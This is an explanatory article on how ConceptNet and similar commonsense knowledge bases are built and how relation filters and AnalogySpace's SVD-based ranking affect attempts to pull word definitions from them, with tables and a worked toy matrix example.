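# Commonsense knowledge bases such as ConceptNet: how they are built, and how relation filters are used to get definitions from them

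## Commonsense assertions, definitions and associations

A commonsense knowledge base stores everyday facts, such as that lemons are sour or that dogs have tails, in a form that a computer program can search. ConceptNet, a free one that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is among the best known. It holds its facts as short labelled statements, many of which came from volunteers on the web. A natural use of such a store is to look up what a word means. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) tried this with ConceptNet 4 in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, and the top answer to "What is a house?" was "Houses usually have windows."

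"A house has windows" is a reasonable fact about houses but a poor answer to "What is a house?", because someone who did not know the word would still not know what it meant. Offices, buses and trains also have windows, and a house with every window bricked up is still a house. Merriam-Webster's entry for *house* opens with "a building that serves as living quarters for one or a few families", which gives the kind of thing a house is, a building, and the use that distinguishes it from barns and banks.

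### What commonsense knowledge is

Artificial intelligence researchers use "common sense" to mean the millions of basic facts that nearly everyone knows, rather than good judgement, its everyday meaning. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004), which describes an early version of the knowledge base, gives the examples that people usually have to turn a doorknob to open a door, and that friends may be unhappy if you forget their birthdays. It also quotes a guess by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that common sense amounts to knowing 30 or 60 million things about the world.

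People seldom write commonsense knowledge down, since writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), an early account of a long project to record this knowledge by hand, defines common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. The lack of written commonsense knowledge became a problem as soon as programs had to process text. Liu and Singh point out that a program without common sense has no basis for reading "I ate some chips with my lunch" as being about potato chips rather than computer chips. It can infer the mood of "I had an awful day" from the word "awful". But "I got fired today" contains no such word, and the program would need the information that people who lose their jobs may run out of money, which they need for food and shelter.

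Most of this knowledge holds only by default. Somebody who hates a job, for example, may be glad to lose it. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that even the rule that every person has a biological mother older than they are must have had an exception, or the number of people ever born would be infinite. Researchers call such knowledge defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. The "usually" in the answer about houses is a sign of this. A fact can be well worth storing even if it is false of some houses, but a definition leaves much less room for exceptions.

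Researchers have wanted to give machines this knowledge almost since the field began. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, observed that no program could yet do certain kinds of verbal reasoning that almost anyone finds easy. He proposed a program, the advice taker, whose users would improve its behaviour by making statements to it. He saw several advantages in statements over commands: they have logical consequences, their order matters less, and the speaker needs to know less about the machine's state. By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. A list of facts, however long, does not meet this definition, but it gives a reasoning program material to draw on.

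By the 1980s, expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to a narrow task, often did impressive work in their field but failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat and colleagues attributed these failures to a lack of general knowledge. They thought this lack also made the programs hard to extend, because people learn new things largely by analogy with what they already know, and the programs contained too little knowledge to do the same.

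### Triples, features and filters

ConceptNet stores each fact as a triple, called an assertion, made up of a concept, a relation and a second concept. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The concepts are ordinary words or short phrases, and the relation comes from a fixed list, with about twenty entries in ConceptNet 4 and 36 in ConceptNet 5.5. Together the facts form a network in which concepts are nodes and assertions are the arrows, or edges, between them.

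The table lists eight edges from ConceptNet's *house* page. They come from version 5.8, which also includes data from dictionaries and other databases, so ConceptNet 4 may not have contained all of them.

| Assertion | In plain English | Feature of "house" |
|---|---|---|
| (house, IsA, building) | A house is a building | IsA building |
| (house, UsedFor, shelter) | People use a house for shelter | UsedFor shelter |
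| (house, HasA, windows) | A house has windows | HasA windows |
| (house, AtLocation, street) | A house stands on a street | AtLocation street |
| (house, CapableOf, burn down) | A house can burn down | CapableOf burn down |
| (cottage, IsA, house) | A cottage is a house | cottage IsA |
| (chimney, PartOf, house) | A chimney is part of a house | chimney PartOf |
| (house, RelatedTo, servant) | "House" has something to do with "servant" | RelatedTo servant |

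ConceptNet 4 stores a direction with each entry because the order of the two concepts matters. Ohlsson and colleagues illustrate this with the difference between "a fawn IsA deer" and "a deer IsA fawn". A few relations, including RelatedTo, Synonym and Antonym, work equally well both ways, and Speer and colleagues marked these as symmetric in ConceptNet 5.5.

A feature is what remains of an assertion when one concept is removed. Without "house", for example, the third row of the table becomes the feature "HasA windows", which is true of an office and false of a spoon. The system that Ohlsson and colleagues used takes a question as one or more concepts and returns a list of features, each with a score.

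A relation filter is a rule that admits or rejects answers according to their relation. A filter that admits only IsA and UsedFor keeps three of the eight edges, the ones for building, shelter and cottage. The cottage edge runs in the wrong direction for defining a house, so a filter that also checked direction would remove it. The remaining two edges give "a building for shelter", which is close to a dictionary definition. Permitting HasA as well would also admit windows. A filter that permits only AtLocation suits the question of where to find a house. Ohlsson and colleagues added a filter to their word-meaning questions because the top answers without one did not always define the word.

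The filter checks only the relation label. ConceptNet 5.8 lists windows as something a house has, as something located at a house, and as a term merely related to "house", so excluding any one of these relations would leave the other two in place.

### Definitions, typical features and loose associations

The relation label does not show whether an answer is a good definition, so a distinction that does not depend on labels is useful.

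A definitional answer gives a word's meaning, usually by naming the kind of thing it is and what sets it apart. ConceptNet 5.8 contains one for "house" in a single assertion, which links "house" to "a construction where people live" through the IsA relation. The same relation also links "house" to "a good investment", "a noun" and "often safer than the outdoors", none of which would help someone who didn't know the word. A network can therefore contain a usable definition and still return something else, depending on how it ranks its answers.

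A typical feature is one that most instances of a concept have, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning. "HasA windows" is typical of houses but is not part of the meaning. Most houses also give shelter, which is part of the definition of a house, so a feature can be both typical and definitional.

A loose association links two things that come to mind together, and it need not reflect a feature that most instances share. "Servant" is loosely associated with "house", for example, though most houses have no servant and are no less typical for it. Volunteers and other sources have supplied stranger associations. ConceptNet's page for the plural *houses* lists "ghosts in it" among the things that houses have, alongside walls, doors and roofs, so even a fairly precise relation like HasA can express a very loose connection.

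Windows and servants are both non-definitional associations, meaning connections that are true or typical of a thing but don't say what it is. A rough way to spot one is to ask whether the word would still apply without the feature, and whether the feature helps distinguish the thing from similar things. A house without windows is still a house, and windows do little to distinguish houses from other buildings. Something that wasn't a building probably wouldn't be called a house, so "building" is the start of a definition, although it distinguishes houses only moderately well because banks are buildings too. The test is imperfect, since even the dictionary's "living quarters" doesn't quite fit a house that has stood empty for ten years.

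### Cyc, WordNet and ConceptNet

A comparison with two older resources shows what ConceptNet's builders wanted to make instead of a dictionary. Doug Lenat started the first, Cyc, in 1984. Its staff, later at the company Cycorp, write facts mostly by hand in a logical language, and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. To write a sentence in this language, they have to decide exactly what it means. Lenat and Marcus note that "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but all Swedes share one king and they do not share a mother. The logical versions keep this difference, which is lost in the triples (Swede, HasA, king) and (Swede, HasA, mother). In the 1985 account, Lenat and colleagues found six readings of the sentence that grebes have small wings. For example, the wings might be short beside a metre stick, for an aquatic bird, or for an aquatic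 bird's body size. Cyc has a separate representation for each reading.

This precision makes Cyc hard to apply to ordinary text, which must first be turned into unambiguous logic. Liu and Singh thought that this difficulty and the public's lack of access to Cyc's full content ruled it out for most work on text. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on a rival approach to commonsense reasoning, says that Cyc's reception outside Cycorp has been lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

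WordNet, which Princeton University began in 1985, is much closer to a dictionary. Its unit is the word sense, one distinct meaning of a word, and Liu and Singh single out its synonym, is-a and part-of relations. It defines the ordinary sense of *house* as "a dwelling that serves as living quarters for one or more families" and gives "building" as the next broader category. That definition is hard to improve on, but WordNet lacks everyday associations. In Liu and Singh's example, its links lead from dog to canine to carnivore to placental mammal, and none leads from dog to pet. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but a new edition of a successor, Open English Wordnet, came out on 31 December 2025.

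Like WordNet, ConceptNet has a simple structure of words joined by labelled links, but its subject matter is closer to Cyc's. Its nodes can also be phrases, such as "buy food", and they can be ambiguous. A single node covers every sense of "house", so the ConceptNet 5.8 page lists a house as a type of building, legislature, audience and TV show. Speer and colleagues accept this because ambiguous terms are easy to extract from ordinary language, which is itself ambiguous.

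Of the 1.6 million assertions in the 2004 version of ConceptNet, about 1.25 million were generic links between concepts, without a specific relation such as UsedFor. Liu and Singh included these links to help programs work out the context of a text, such as where a story takes place or which meaning of a search term is likelier. Almost any dependable association is of some use for this. For example, a story that mentions windows, a roof and a kitchen probably takes place in a house, so a link between "house" and "window" is useful whether or not it helps to define either word.

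## How ConceptNet turns volunteers' sentences into assertions

Most of ConceptNet 4 began as English sentences that volunteers typed into a website called Open Mind Common Sense. Software split each sentence into two concepts and labeled the relation between them. A relation filter uses only that label, so it can fail if nobody asked the volunteers for the right kind of fact or if the software parsed their sentences incorrectly.

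### Prompts and a guessing game

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened the site to the public in 2000. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, explains that the project considered using Cyc's logical language but could not expect ordinary people to learn it, so the volunteers wrote in plain English. The site encouraged sentences that "even a child could understand". By 2002 about 8,000 people had supplied some 400,000 pieces of knowledge. In 2004 Liu and Singh counted over 700,000 sentences from more than 14,000 people.

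The site offered about 25 activities in 2002. Many used a template with a gap, such as "A hammer is for ____", "People want ____" or "Somewhere you find a bed is ____". The template largely determines what kind of fact a volunteer enters. Someone who completes "Somewhere you find a house is ____" will probably write "on a street", even if they could have explained the word "house" well.

ConceptNet 4 pairs most of its relations with a question, and *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis* (Diochnos, 2013) lists these questions. UsedFor goes with "What do you use it for?", AtLocation with "Where would you find it?" and CapableOf with "What can it do?" An answer to the IsA question, "What kind of thing is it?", gives the first half of a definition. Only the DefinedAs question, "How do you define it?", requires a whole definition as its answer.

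Other activities invited free text, and a single prompt could draw very different kinds of statements. One activity showed volunteers a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor. Their responses included "A stethoscope is a piece of medical equipment", which could begin a definition, and "People with colds sneeze", which gives a typical feature. Someone also wrote that the doctor might have worn a white coat.

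Singh found template answers clearer and easier for software to parse, but worried that templates alone would capture only a small part of what people could express, so the site kept both formats. When Singh sorted the 400,000 entries by wording, scripts and plans made up 14.4%, causes and functions 11.9%, and locations 10.2%. About a third fitted none of the patterns, and the breakdown has no class for definitions.

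Volunteers also leave out facts that nobody would think of saying. In Diochnos's example, engine oil is part of a car and cars are found in towns, so there is engine oil in towns, but no one is likely to type this into a website. A later version of the site, Open Mind Commons, tried to fill the more useful gaps. Havasi, Speer and Alonso explain in *ConceptNet 3* (2007) that the site looked for pairs of concepts with many assertions in common. If it had a fact about one but not the other, it asked visitors about the missing fact.

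A second source of English facts was Verbosity, an online guessing game for two players. The narrator gets a secret word and describes it by completing sentence templates, and the other player tries to guess it as fast as possible. People play for fun, and researchers can collect the completed templates. Players do better with clues that bring the word to mind, even if those clues don't define it. For "house", "it has a chimney" might get the answer sooner than "it is a kind of building". ConceptNet's website describes what it takes from such games as knowledge about "people's intuitive word associations".

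### From a sentence to a triple

Diochnos traced the sentence "bread knives are for cutting bread" through the database. It has the same form as the hammer template, though a volunteer could equally have typed it as free text.

The software first corrects common spelling mistakes and breaks complicated sentences into simpler ones. It then compares each sentence with an ordered list of patterns, each with two slots and one relation. According to Havasi and colleagues, a noun phrase followed by "is a kind of" and another noun phrase produces IsA, "is made of" produces MadeOf, and "is used for" followed by a verb phrase produces UsedFor. Wording such as "is for" also produces UsedFor, so a sentence saying that bread knives are for cutting bread fills the slots with "bread knives" and "cutting bread".

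The form of the sentence thus determines the relation. This works well for templates, because the researchers knew which relation each template should give when they wrote it. Free text is harder. Volunteers often wrote sentences of the form "X is a Y", but many other sentences look similar, so the software also has to check that X and Y are both noun phrases.

Next, the software normalises the two phrases so that different wordings of the same idea end up at the same node. ConceptNet 3 did this by removing punctuation and very common words, reducing the remaining words to their stems, and sorting the stems alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci". This method also merges some phrases that look alike but differ in meaning, which Havasi and colleagues considered acceptable when working with ambiguous text. ConceptNet 4 has more readable concepts. For example,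 "bread knives" becomes "bread knife" and "cutting bread" becomes "cut bread". The software then stores the assertion (bread knife, UsedFor, cut bread) with a link to the original sentence.

The 2004 version of ConceptNet had about fifty extraction rules. If none of them gave a suitable relation, a sentence with useful words in it could still become a generic ConceptuallyRelatedTo link. Other sentences produced more than one assertion. Liu and Singh's software split "A lime is a sour fruit" into two, that a lime is a fruit and that a lime is sour. The original sentence was a small definition, but the triples don't record that its two parts belong together.

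The same version also added generalisations that no volunteer had entered. If apples, bananas and peaches were all fruits and all sweet, the software inferred that fruit is sweet. Sweetness is typical of fruit, but some fruits, such as limes, are not sweet. The 2004 database counted inferred facts separately from those that people had typed, and its search tools gave the inferred facts less weight.

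### Confidence score, polarity and frequency marking

An assertion in ConceptNet 4 also has three numerical values that are easy to confuse. The confidence score reflects how much support the assertion has had from people. Polarity records whether it affirms or denies something, and frequency records an adverb such as "usually".

A new assertion starts with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. The score rises when other people independently enter the same thing, and visitors to Open Mind Commons could also raise or lower it by one point. Havasi and colleagues reported that most of the points came from repeated entries. The top assertion in their English data was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered independently. Statements with a score of zero or below counted as unreliable, and Open Mind Commons ignored them when drawing analogies.

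In ConceptNet 4, English scores run from −10, for "college is a kind of musical instrument", to 147, for (baseball, IsA, sport). About 13% of the English assertions score zero or less. A high score is decent evidence that a statement is familiar and that people agree with it, but many familiar statements don't define anything. "Bottles are often made of plastic" is one of the best-supported sentences in the database, with a score of 48, but it doesn't define a bottle, because bottles can also be made of glass.

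An assertion's polarity, which is whether it affirms or denies something, is separate from its score. "People don't want to be hurt" is negative but has a high score because many people agree with it. Nonsense such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl" deserves a low score even though it is positive. ConceptNet 3 stored polarity as 1 or −1. ConceptNet 4 has no separate column for it, so a program reads the polarity from the sign of the frequency value.

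Diochnos lists those values. "Always" counts as 10, "almost always" as 9, "usually" as 8, "often" as 7, "sometimes" as 4 and "occasionally" as 2. A sentence without any such word gets 5. "Rarely" counts as −2, "not" as −5 and "never" as −10. These values are fixed for each word and are not based on measurements of how often the facts hold.

The marking could help separate definitions from typical features, since a definition should have few exceptions, but people rarely include the adverbs. Of the 492,389 English assertions with positive scores, about 95% are unmarked, while 1,772 have "usually" and 386 have "always". The sentences "houses have windows" and "houses are buildings" both produce assertions with the value 5.

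Better marking would not solve the problem anyway, because score, polarity and frequency do not indicate whether a fact is definitional. For example, every house weighs more than a teaspoon, so this fact could have a score of 100, positive polarity and the word "always", but it does not help define a house.

### Wrong labels and contradictions

The relation label is therefore the best clue available, but it is sometimes wrong. Diochnos found the assertion (pen, IsA, write) with a score of 74, which makes it one of the well-supported assertions in the database. The sentence linked to it, "a pen is something you write with", is a good answer to "What is a pen?", but the software turned it into the claim that a pen is a kind of "write". A filter that admits IsA would accept this assertion.

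Voting may do little to catch such mistakes. Open Mind Common Sense showed visitors English sentences rather than triples, so people could approve a sensible sentence without seeing that its triple had the wrong label.

Another error is confusion between HasA and IsA. Diochnos found it while searching for rules of the form "if X is near Y, and Y is part of Z, then X is a Z". The rule is silly, but the database contained its conclusion in 253 of the 4,252 cases where it applied (6%). Most of the conclusions he checked were false or made no sense. One was (desk, IsA, school). A volunteer had written "Schools have desks", and at some point this had become "Desk is a type of school".

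Diochnos suspected a programming error and thought that fixing it might remove many wrong assertions. Such mislabeling also makes it harder to filter for definitions. "Schools have desks" describes a typical feature, just like "Houses have windows", so excluding HasA should remove it. With the wrong label, it passes the filter and also becomes nonsense.

ConceptNet 4 also contains contradictions. It has "man is a kind of animal", with a score of 3, and "man is not animal", with a score of 1. Both assertions have the same relation and concepts, but their frequency values are 5 and −5. The first sentence presumably uses the biological sense of "animal" and the second the everyday one, but ConceptNet 4 has a single node for all senses of a word. A system that kept every assertion with a positive score would keep both.

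The links between assertions and their sources have faults of their own:

- For 833 English assertions, the stored relation differs from the relation of the sentence pattern linked to it. The bread knife is one of them. Its UsedFor label is right, but the linked pattern is the much looser "X are Y", which belongs to IsA.
- For another 2,480, the frequency value disagrees with the pattern. The database correctly says that milk is found in a refrigerator, while the pattern linked to this assertion carries the value for "not".
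- The assertion (snake, HasA, leg) has a score of −7, although its linked sentence is the true statement "A snake does not have legs".
- About 7% of the English assertions have no usable link to an extracted sentence at all, which makes their labels harder to check.

These cases show that label errors exist and that some have high scores, but Diochnos gives no overall error rate. Neither does the older quality check that Havasi and colleagues cite. In 2002, human judges looked at a random sample of the Open Mind Common Sense material and found three quarters of it "largely true" and 84% common enough for someone to know by high school. They were judging what the volunteers wrote, so "Schools have desks" would easily pass, even though software later introduced an error when processing it.

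### Versions, sources and present status

ConceptNet has changed so much between versions that a result from one may not carry over to another. The table gives the main figures.

| Version | Size | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet 2.0 (2004) | 1.6 million assertions, 300,000 concepts | 20 |
| ConceptNet 3 (2007) | Over 150,000 concepts | 21 basic types |
| ConceptNet 4, English part | 566,094 assertions, 279,497 concepts | 27 in use |
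| ConceptNet 5.5 (2016) | Over 21 million assertions, 8 million concepts in many languages | 36 core relations |

ConceptNet appears to shrink after 2004 mostly because generic links made up 78% of that year's release. Liu and Singh called these links k-lines, a term from Minsky's work on memory. Only about 400,000 of the 2004 assertions had a specific relation. The English part of ConceptNet 4 has only 23,097 ConceptuallyRelatedTo links and about 543,000 assertions with other relations, so it is the larger of the two for looking up particular kinds of fact.

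The relation list grew fairly haphazardly. Liu and Singh say that it reflected the original templates and some common patterns in the free text. The makers of ConceptNet 3 added CreatedBy partly to match a linguistic theory, the Generative Lexicon, which describes a word's meaning through a thing's basic type, parts, purpose and origin. IsA, PartOf and UsedFor already corresponded well to the first three. ConceptNet 4 has only 586 English assertions for CreatedBy. Five other relations have fewer than 200 each, including two about the character and intensity of pain. Only 21 of the 27 relations have more than 1,000 assertions, so it is reasonable to describe ConceptNet 4, as people usually do, as having about twenty relations.

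ConceptNet 5, which Speer and Havasi (2012) presented in *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5*, relied much less on volunteers. By version 5.5, it combined their sentences and data from the word games with WordNet and its counterparts in other languages, part of Cyc's hierarchy of categories, a Japanese dictionary and facts from Wikipedia's information boxes. Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, supplied 18.1 million of the roughly 21 million edges. Speer and colleagues nevertheless credit the volunteers and the games with much of ConceptNet's character, since these supply many of the more specific relations.

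Version 5.5 also stopped reducing English words to a base form. Earlier versions treated "drive" and "driving" as one term and turned "United States" into "unite state". Version 5.5 keeps the forms as separate terms and links them with a relation called FormOf, so "house" and "houses" now have separate pages with different facts. The version 5.5 paper gives the number of core relations as 36 but lists only 35. HasSubevent, which means that one event happens as part of another, is missing from the list but appears in later data.

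ConceptNet still contains the old assertions. Its website shows a sample record from version 5.7 for the assertion that you can use an example to explain something. The record has the relation UsedFor and a weight of 1, and it lists the volunteer's name and ConceptNet 4's English data as the origin. Mislabelled assertions could have been carried over in the same way, unless somebody removed them.

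The newest version shown on ConceptNet's word pages is 5.8. The public website was still online in December 2025, with browsable pages and an interface for programs. According to the site, ConceptNet was then an open-source project of the company Luminoso Technologies. It no longer collects sentences from visitors, and Open Mind Common Sense and Verbosity have closed. The site's advice for anyone who wants to add a term is to put it in Wiktionary and wait for a future build.

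### How unevenly the relations are filled

Adding dictionary data greatly changed how common each relation was in ConceptNet. In *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, Shen and Kejriwal (2020) drew a random sample of 4 million triples from version 5.7, in all languages, after removing links to outside websites. The table compares this sample with the English part of ConceptNet 4.

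| Relation | ConceptNet 4, English | Share | Sample of version 5.7 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic link (ConceptuallyRelatedTo, later RelatedTo) | 23,097 | 4.1% | 1,501,359 | 37.5% |
| IsA | 111,547 | 19.7% | 100,451 | 2.5% |
| HasProperty | 93,384 | 16.5% | 3,573 | 0.09% |
| HasA | 55,311 | 9.8% | 2,962 | 0.07% |
| UsedFor | 52,135 | 9.2% | 13,212 | 0.33% |
| AtLocation | 49,508 | 8.7% | 4,497 | 0.11% |
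| DefinedAs | 6,500 | 1.1% | 433 | 0.01% |

RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf together make up 81% of the sample. The shares lower down are small mostly because ConceptNet added so many dictionary entries in many languages, not because it discarded its older facts. Speer and colleagues note that specific relations such as UsedFor tend to connect common words, while rarer words often have only Synonym or RelatedTo. A filter that removes generic links may therefore work reasonably well for "house" but leave nothing for an unusual word.

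The two versions also differ in their ratio of IsA assertions, which name a category, to HasA assertions, which name a typical feature. The ratio is about two to one in ConceptNet 4 and 34 to one in the sample of version 5.7. In ConceptNet 4, only 41% of HasA assertions have a positive score, compared with 85% of IsA assertions, and HasA accounts for 44% of all the English assertions that score zero or less. Dropping those assertions raises the ratio to about four to one but still leaves 22,786 HasA assertions.

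ConceptNet has far too few assertions that use DefinedAs, the obvious relation for finding definitions. In ConceptNet 4, they would cover about 2% of the concepts even if each belonged to a different concept. In the sample of version 5.7, about one triple in 9,000 has this label. A filter meant to find definitions therefore has to rely on other relations, chiefly IsA, and accept that it will also return assertions that aren't definitions.

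Common words have the opposite problem, too many links. "House" has 1,089 links with positive scores in ConceptNet 4, so a program that must give a single answer has to rank them. It can use the confidence score. The system that answered "Houses usually have windows" instead used AnalogySpace, a matrix that combines evidence from many assertions.

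## How AnalogySpace ranks answers, and why shared features rise

AnalogySpace adjusts the score of every fact about a concept according to what ConceptNet contains about similar things, so the best-supported fact may not rank first. This adjustment is meant to fill gaps in the database, and it does so fairly well. It also favours features that many similar things share, which may explain why a question about houses returned windows.

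### Guessing by analogy

AnalogySpace grew out of an earlier method called cumulative analogy. Chklovski built this method into Learner, a program that made up questions for volunteers on the web (*Using Analogy to Acquire Commonsense Knowledge from Human Contributors*, 2003). If Learner's facts about newspapers resembled its facts about books and magazines, and it also had the facts that books and magazines contain information, it would ask whether newspapers do too. Every similar thing with the feature adds to the evidence, so one bad comparison does little harm.

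Volunteers answered yes to 45% of these questions, answered no to 28% and marked 13% as nonsense. When Learner used random things in place of similar ones, only 8% got a yes. Analogy is therefore much better than chance at guessing true facts, but it can get wrong the features that tell similar things apart, which a definition depends on. Learner's wrong guesses included that a crab is a kind of fish, that a guitar is a brass instrument and that dogs purr when stroked. Guitars have a lot in common with trumpets, and dogs with cats, but they differ on these features.

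Cumulative analogy also became too slow for a website once the database held hundreds of thousands of assertions, and it counted only exact matches between features. *AnalogySpace* (Speer, Havasi and Lieberman, 2008) dealt with both problems by turning ConceptNet into a matrix.

### The matrix

The matrix, A, has a row for each concept and a column for each feature. Each assertion fills two cells, because removing either of its concepts leaves a feature. For example, (trunk, PartOf, car) fills the cell for "PartOf car" in the row for "trunk" and the cell for "trunk PartOf" in the row for "car".

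The number in the cell is the assertion's confidence score, with a minus sign if the assertion is a denial. Speer (2007), in *Learning Common Sense Knowledge from User Interaction and Principal Component Analysis*, gives the example of "Pigs can't fly", whose score of 2 became −2 in the row for "pig" under "CapableOf fly". Assertions with a score of zero or less are left out of the matrix. All other cells contain 0, which means only that ConceptNet has no information.

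Concepts that occur in very few assertions slow the calculation and contribute little, so the 2008 version required at least four assertions per concept. Speer's 2007 version required five, which left 12,671 concepts and 69,236 features, and fewer than one cell in a thousand had a value. In the later version that Ohlsson and colleagues used, leaving out poorly supported assertions reduced the number of English concepts from about 275,000 to about 22,000.

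ConceptNet had hundreds of assertions about "person" and only a few about "turtle", and a row with many large numbers tends to dominate any comparison. Without a correction, "tortoise" came out as more similar to "person" than to "turtle". Speer therefore divided each row by √(length² + 25), where length is the square root of the sum of the row's squared entries. Dividing by length alone, which is called row normalisation, would give every row a length of 1, so a concept with a single known feature would count as much as "person". With Speer's formula, a row of length 50 shrinks to 0.995, and a row of length 1 shrinks to 0.196.

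### Keeping the strongest patterns

The similarity of two concepts is the dot product of their rows, found by multiplying the two numbers in each column and adding up the results. It rises with every feature the concepts share, and falls when one concept has a feature that ConceptNet lists as false for the other.

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites the matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a weight for every concept, a weight for every feature, and a singular value that measures how strong the pattern is. A truncated SVD keeps the k strongest patterns and discards the rest:

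A ≈ Aₖ = Uₖ Σₖ Vₖᵀ

Uₖ contains the concept weights, Vₖ the feature weights and Σₖ the singular values. The new score for a concept and a feature is the sum, over the k patterns, of the concept's weight times the singular value times the feature's weight. The resulting matrix approximates A with the smallest total squared error possible with k patterns.

The designers usually kept 50 or 100 patterns. In Speer's 2007 analysis, the strongest pattern separated things people want from things they don't, and the second concerned what people can do. The third separated objects and places from events, and its five heaviest features on the object side all described location, such as "AtLocation desk" and "AtLocation home". These divisions are sensible, but none of them sorts things by kind, as a dictionary would.

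Because Aₖ has fewer patterns than A, it cannot reproduce every cell. A cell that held 0 may become positive if similar concepts have the feature, which is how AnalogySpace guesses new facts. A value with little support from similar concepts shrinks. Speer and colleagues call this smoothing, and it is useful in a database that contains assertions like "Books taste good". But the calculation shrinks the value of any fact that fits badly with the rest, whether the fact is a mistake or is what makes the concept different from its neighbours.

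Speer added statements such as "a dog is a dog" to the matrix so that kinds of dog would inherit the features of dogs. But pianos are similar to musical instruments, so the feature "IsA piano" could spread from pianos to musical instruments in general, giving "a musical instrument is a piano". This error could occur because similarity works in both directions, while IsA works in only one. To guess IsA facts, Speer kept a second SVD without the added statements.

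### From a question to a ranked list

For a question about one concept, AnalogySpace takes that concept's row of Aₖ and sorts the features by score. For a question with several concepts, it builds a query vector q with a 1 for each concept in the question and a 0 for every other concept. Multiplying q by Aₖ adds those concepts' rows together, and the feature with the highest total is the answer. For a question about putting a knife in your mouth, AnalogySpace would add the rows for "knife" and "mouth", among others.

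Speer used the same scores to check facts already in ConceptNet. For "book", the five best-supported facts were that you find books at school, on your desk, in a library, on a table and in a cabinet. The highest-ranked fact that wasn't about location was that a book is used for learning, so any IsA fact about books must have ranked lower. "Books taste good" rightly came last, but "Books contain pictures" was also among the five lowest non-zero scores, although it is a reasonable thing to say about books and would not be true of most things on a desk.

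This ranking fits the idea that shared features rank higher, since many objects are found on desks and tables. It does not prove that idea, because the volunteers may have entered more location facts about books or agreed on them more often.

Adding concepts together to represent a category can also bring up things outside it. When Speer combined "chair", "table", "desk", "bed" and "couch" to represent furniture and searched for similar concepts, "floor" and "carpet" both ranked above "table", one of the original five.

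### Testing whether the guesses were true

Speer and colleagues tested AnalogySpace on 40 college students and recent graduates, most of whom had never used Open Mind. Each of them rated 60 English sentences, a quarter from each of four sources:

- Existing ConceptNet assertions with a confidence score of at least 2.
- New assertions from AnalogySpace, with k = 50.
- New assertions from an older method that ran a separate SVD for each relation.
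- Random combinations of concepts and features.

"Generally true" earned 2 points, "sometimes" or "somewhat" true earned 1, and "don't know" or "opinion" earned 0. Every other answer cost a point.

| Source of the sentences | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People | 1.315 |
| AnalogySpace | 1.025 |
| Separate SVD for each relation | 0.882 |
| Random combinations | −0.644 |

Participants used the scale very differently, so the researchers also rescaled each person's ratings so that their average was 0 for random sentences and 100 for human sentences. On this new scale, AnalogySpace scored 87.5 and the older method 78.1. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.4-point difference ran from 1.0 to 17.8, so AnalogySpace was probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

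The designers credited the improvement to combining all the relations in one matrix. What a thing has can then affect guesses about what it is, what it is for and where it is found. This makes the guesses more accurate overall, but it can also cause one thing to be given another's category merely because they have the same parts.

The participants judged only whether sentences were true, so "Houses have windows" would have received the top score, the same score as a perfect definition.

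Later tuning had the same goal. *Divisi* (Speer, Arnold and Havasi, 2010) describes the software that ran AnalogySpace on ConceptNet 4, and reports how often it put pairs of assertions in the same order as human ratings did. With k = 100, the orders matched 68.47% of the time without normalisation and 67.66% with normalised rows. The best method, at 70.77%, divided each cell by the geometric mean of its row's length and its column's length. Results were about equally good for k between roughly 100 and 200. These settings are good for predicting what people will accept as true, but the best settings for finding definitions could be quite different.

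### A toy example

An example with four concepts, three features and made-up scores shows how smoothing can change an answer. The matrix leaves out features that run in the other direction, such as "house HasA".

| Concept | HasA window | HasA door | IsA dwelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| School | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Train | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before any smoothing, the highest-scoring feature for "house" is "IsA dwelling", which outscores "HasA window" 2 to 1. "A dwelling" would be a decent answer to "What is a house?"

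Now reduce the matrix to one dimension by keeping only its strongest pattern. The pattern has a singular value of 3.076. Its weight is 0.707 for "house" and 0.408 for each of the other concepts. Among the features, it is 0.628 for windows, the same for doors, and 0.460 for dwellings. The new scores for "house" are:

- HasA window: 0.707 × 3.076 × 0.628 ≈ 1.37
- IsA dwelling: 0.707 × 3.076 × 0.460 ≈ 1.00

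Windows and doors now tie for the highest score. All four concepts have both, so the strongest pattern mostly describes things with windows and doors. Only "house" supports "IsA dwelling", and that feature's score drops by half.

The next table compares "house" with "school", and adds what happens if each row is first scaled to length 1.

| Concept | Method | HasA window | HasA door | IsA dwelling |
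|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Original scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| House | One dimension | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| House | Rows scaled, then one dimension | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| School | Original scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School | One dimension | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| School | Rows scaled, then one dimension | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Scaling the rows lowers the definition's relative score. "House" had the longest row, so scaling reduces its influence on the pattern, and windows now score about four times as high as dwellings. Divisi's preferred normalisation gives a result between the scaled and unscaled versions, with scores of about 0.59 for windows and 0.26 for dwellings.

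"School" now also scores as a dwelling. It had no support for that feature at first, but it shares windows and doors with "house". With scaled rows, it scores 0.17 as a dwelling, higher than the 0.12 for "house". "Car" and "train" get the same dwelling scores as "school".

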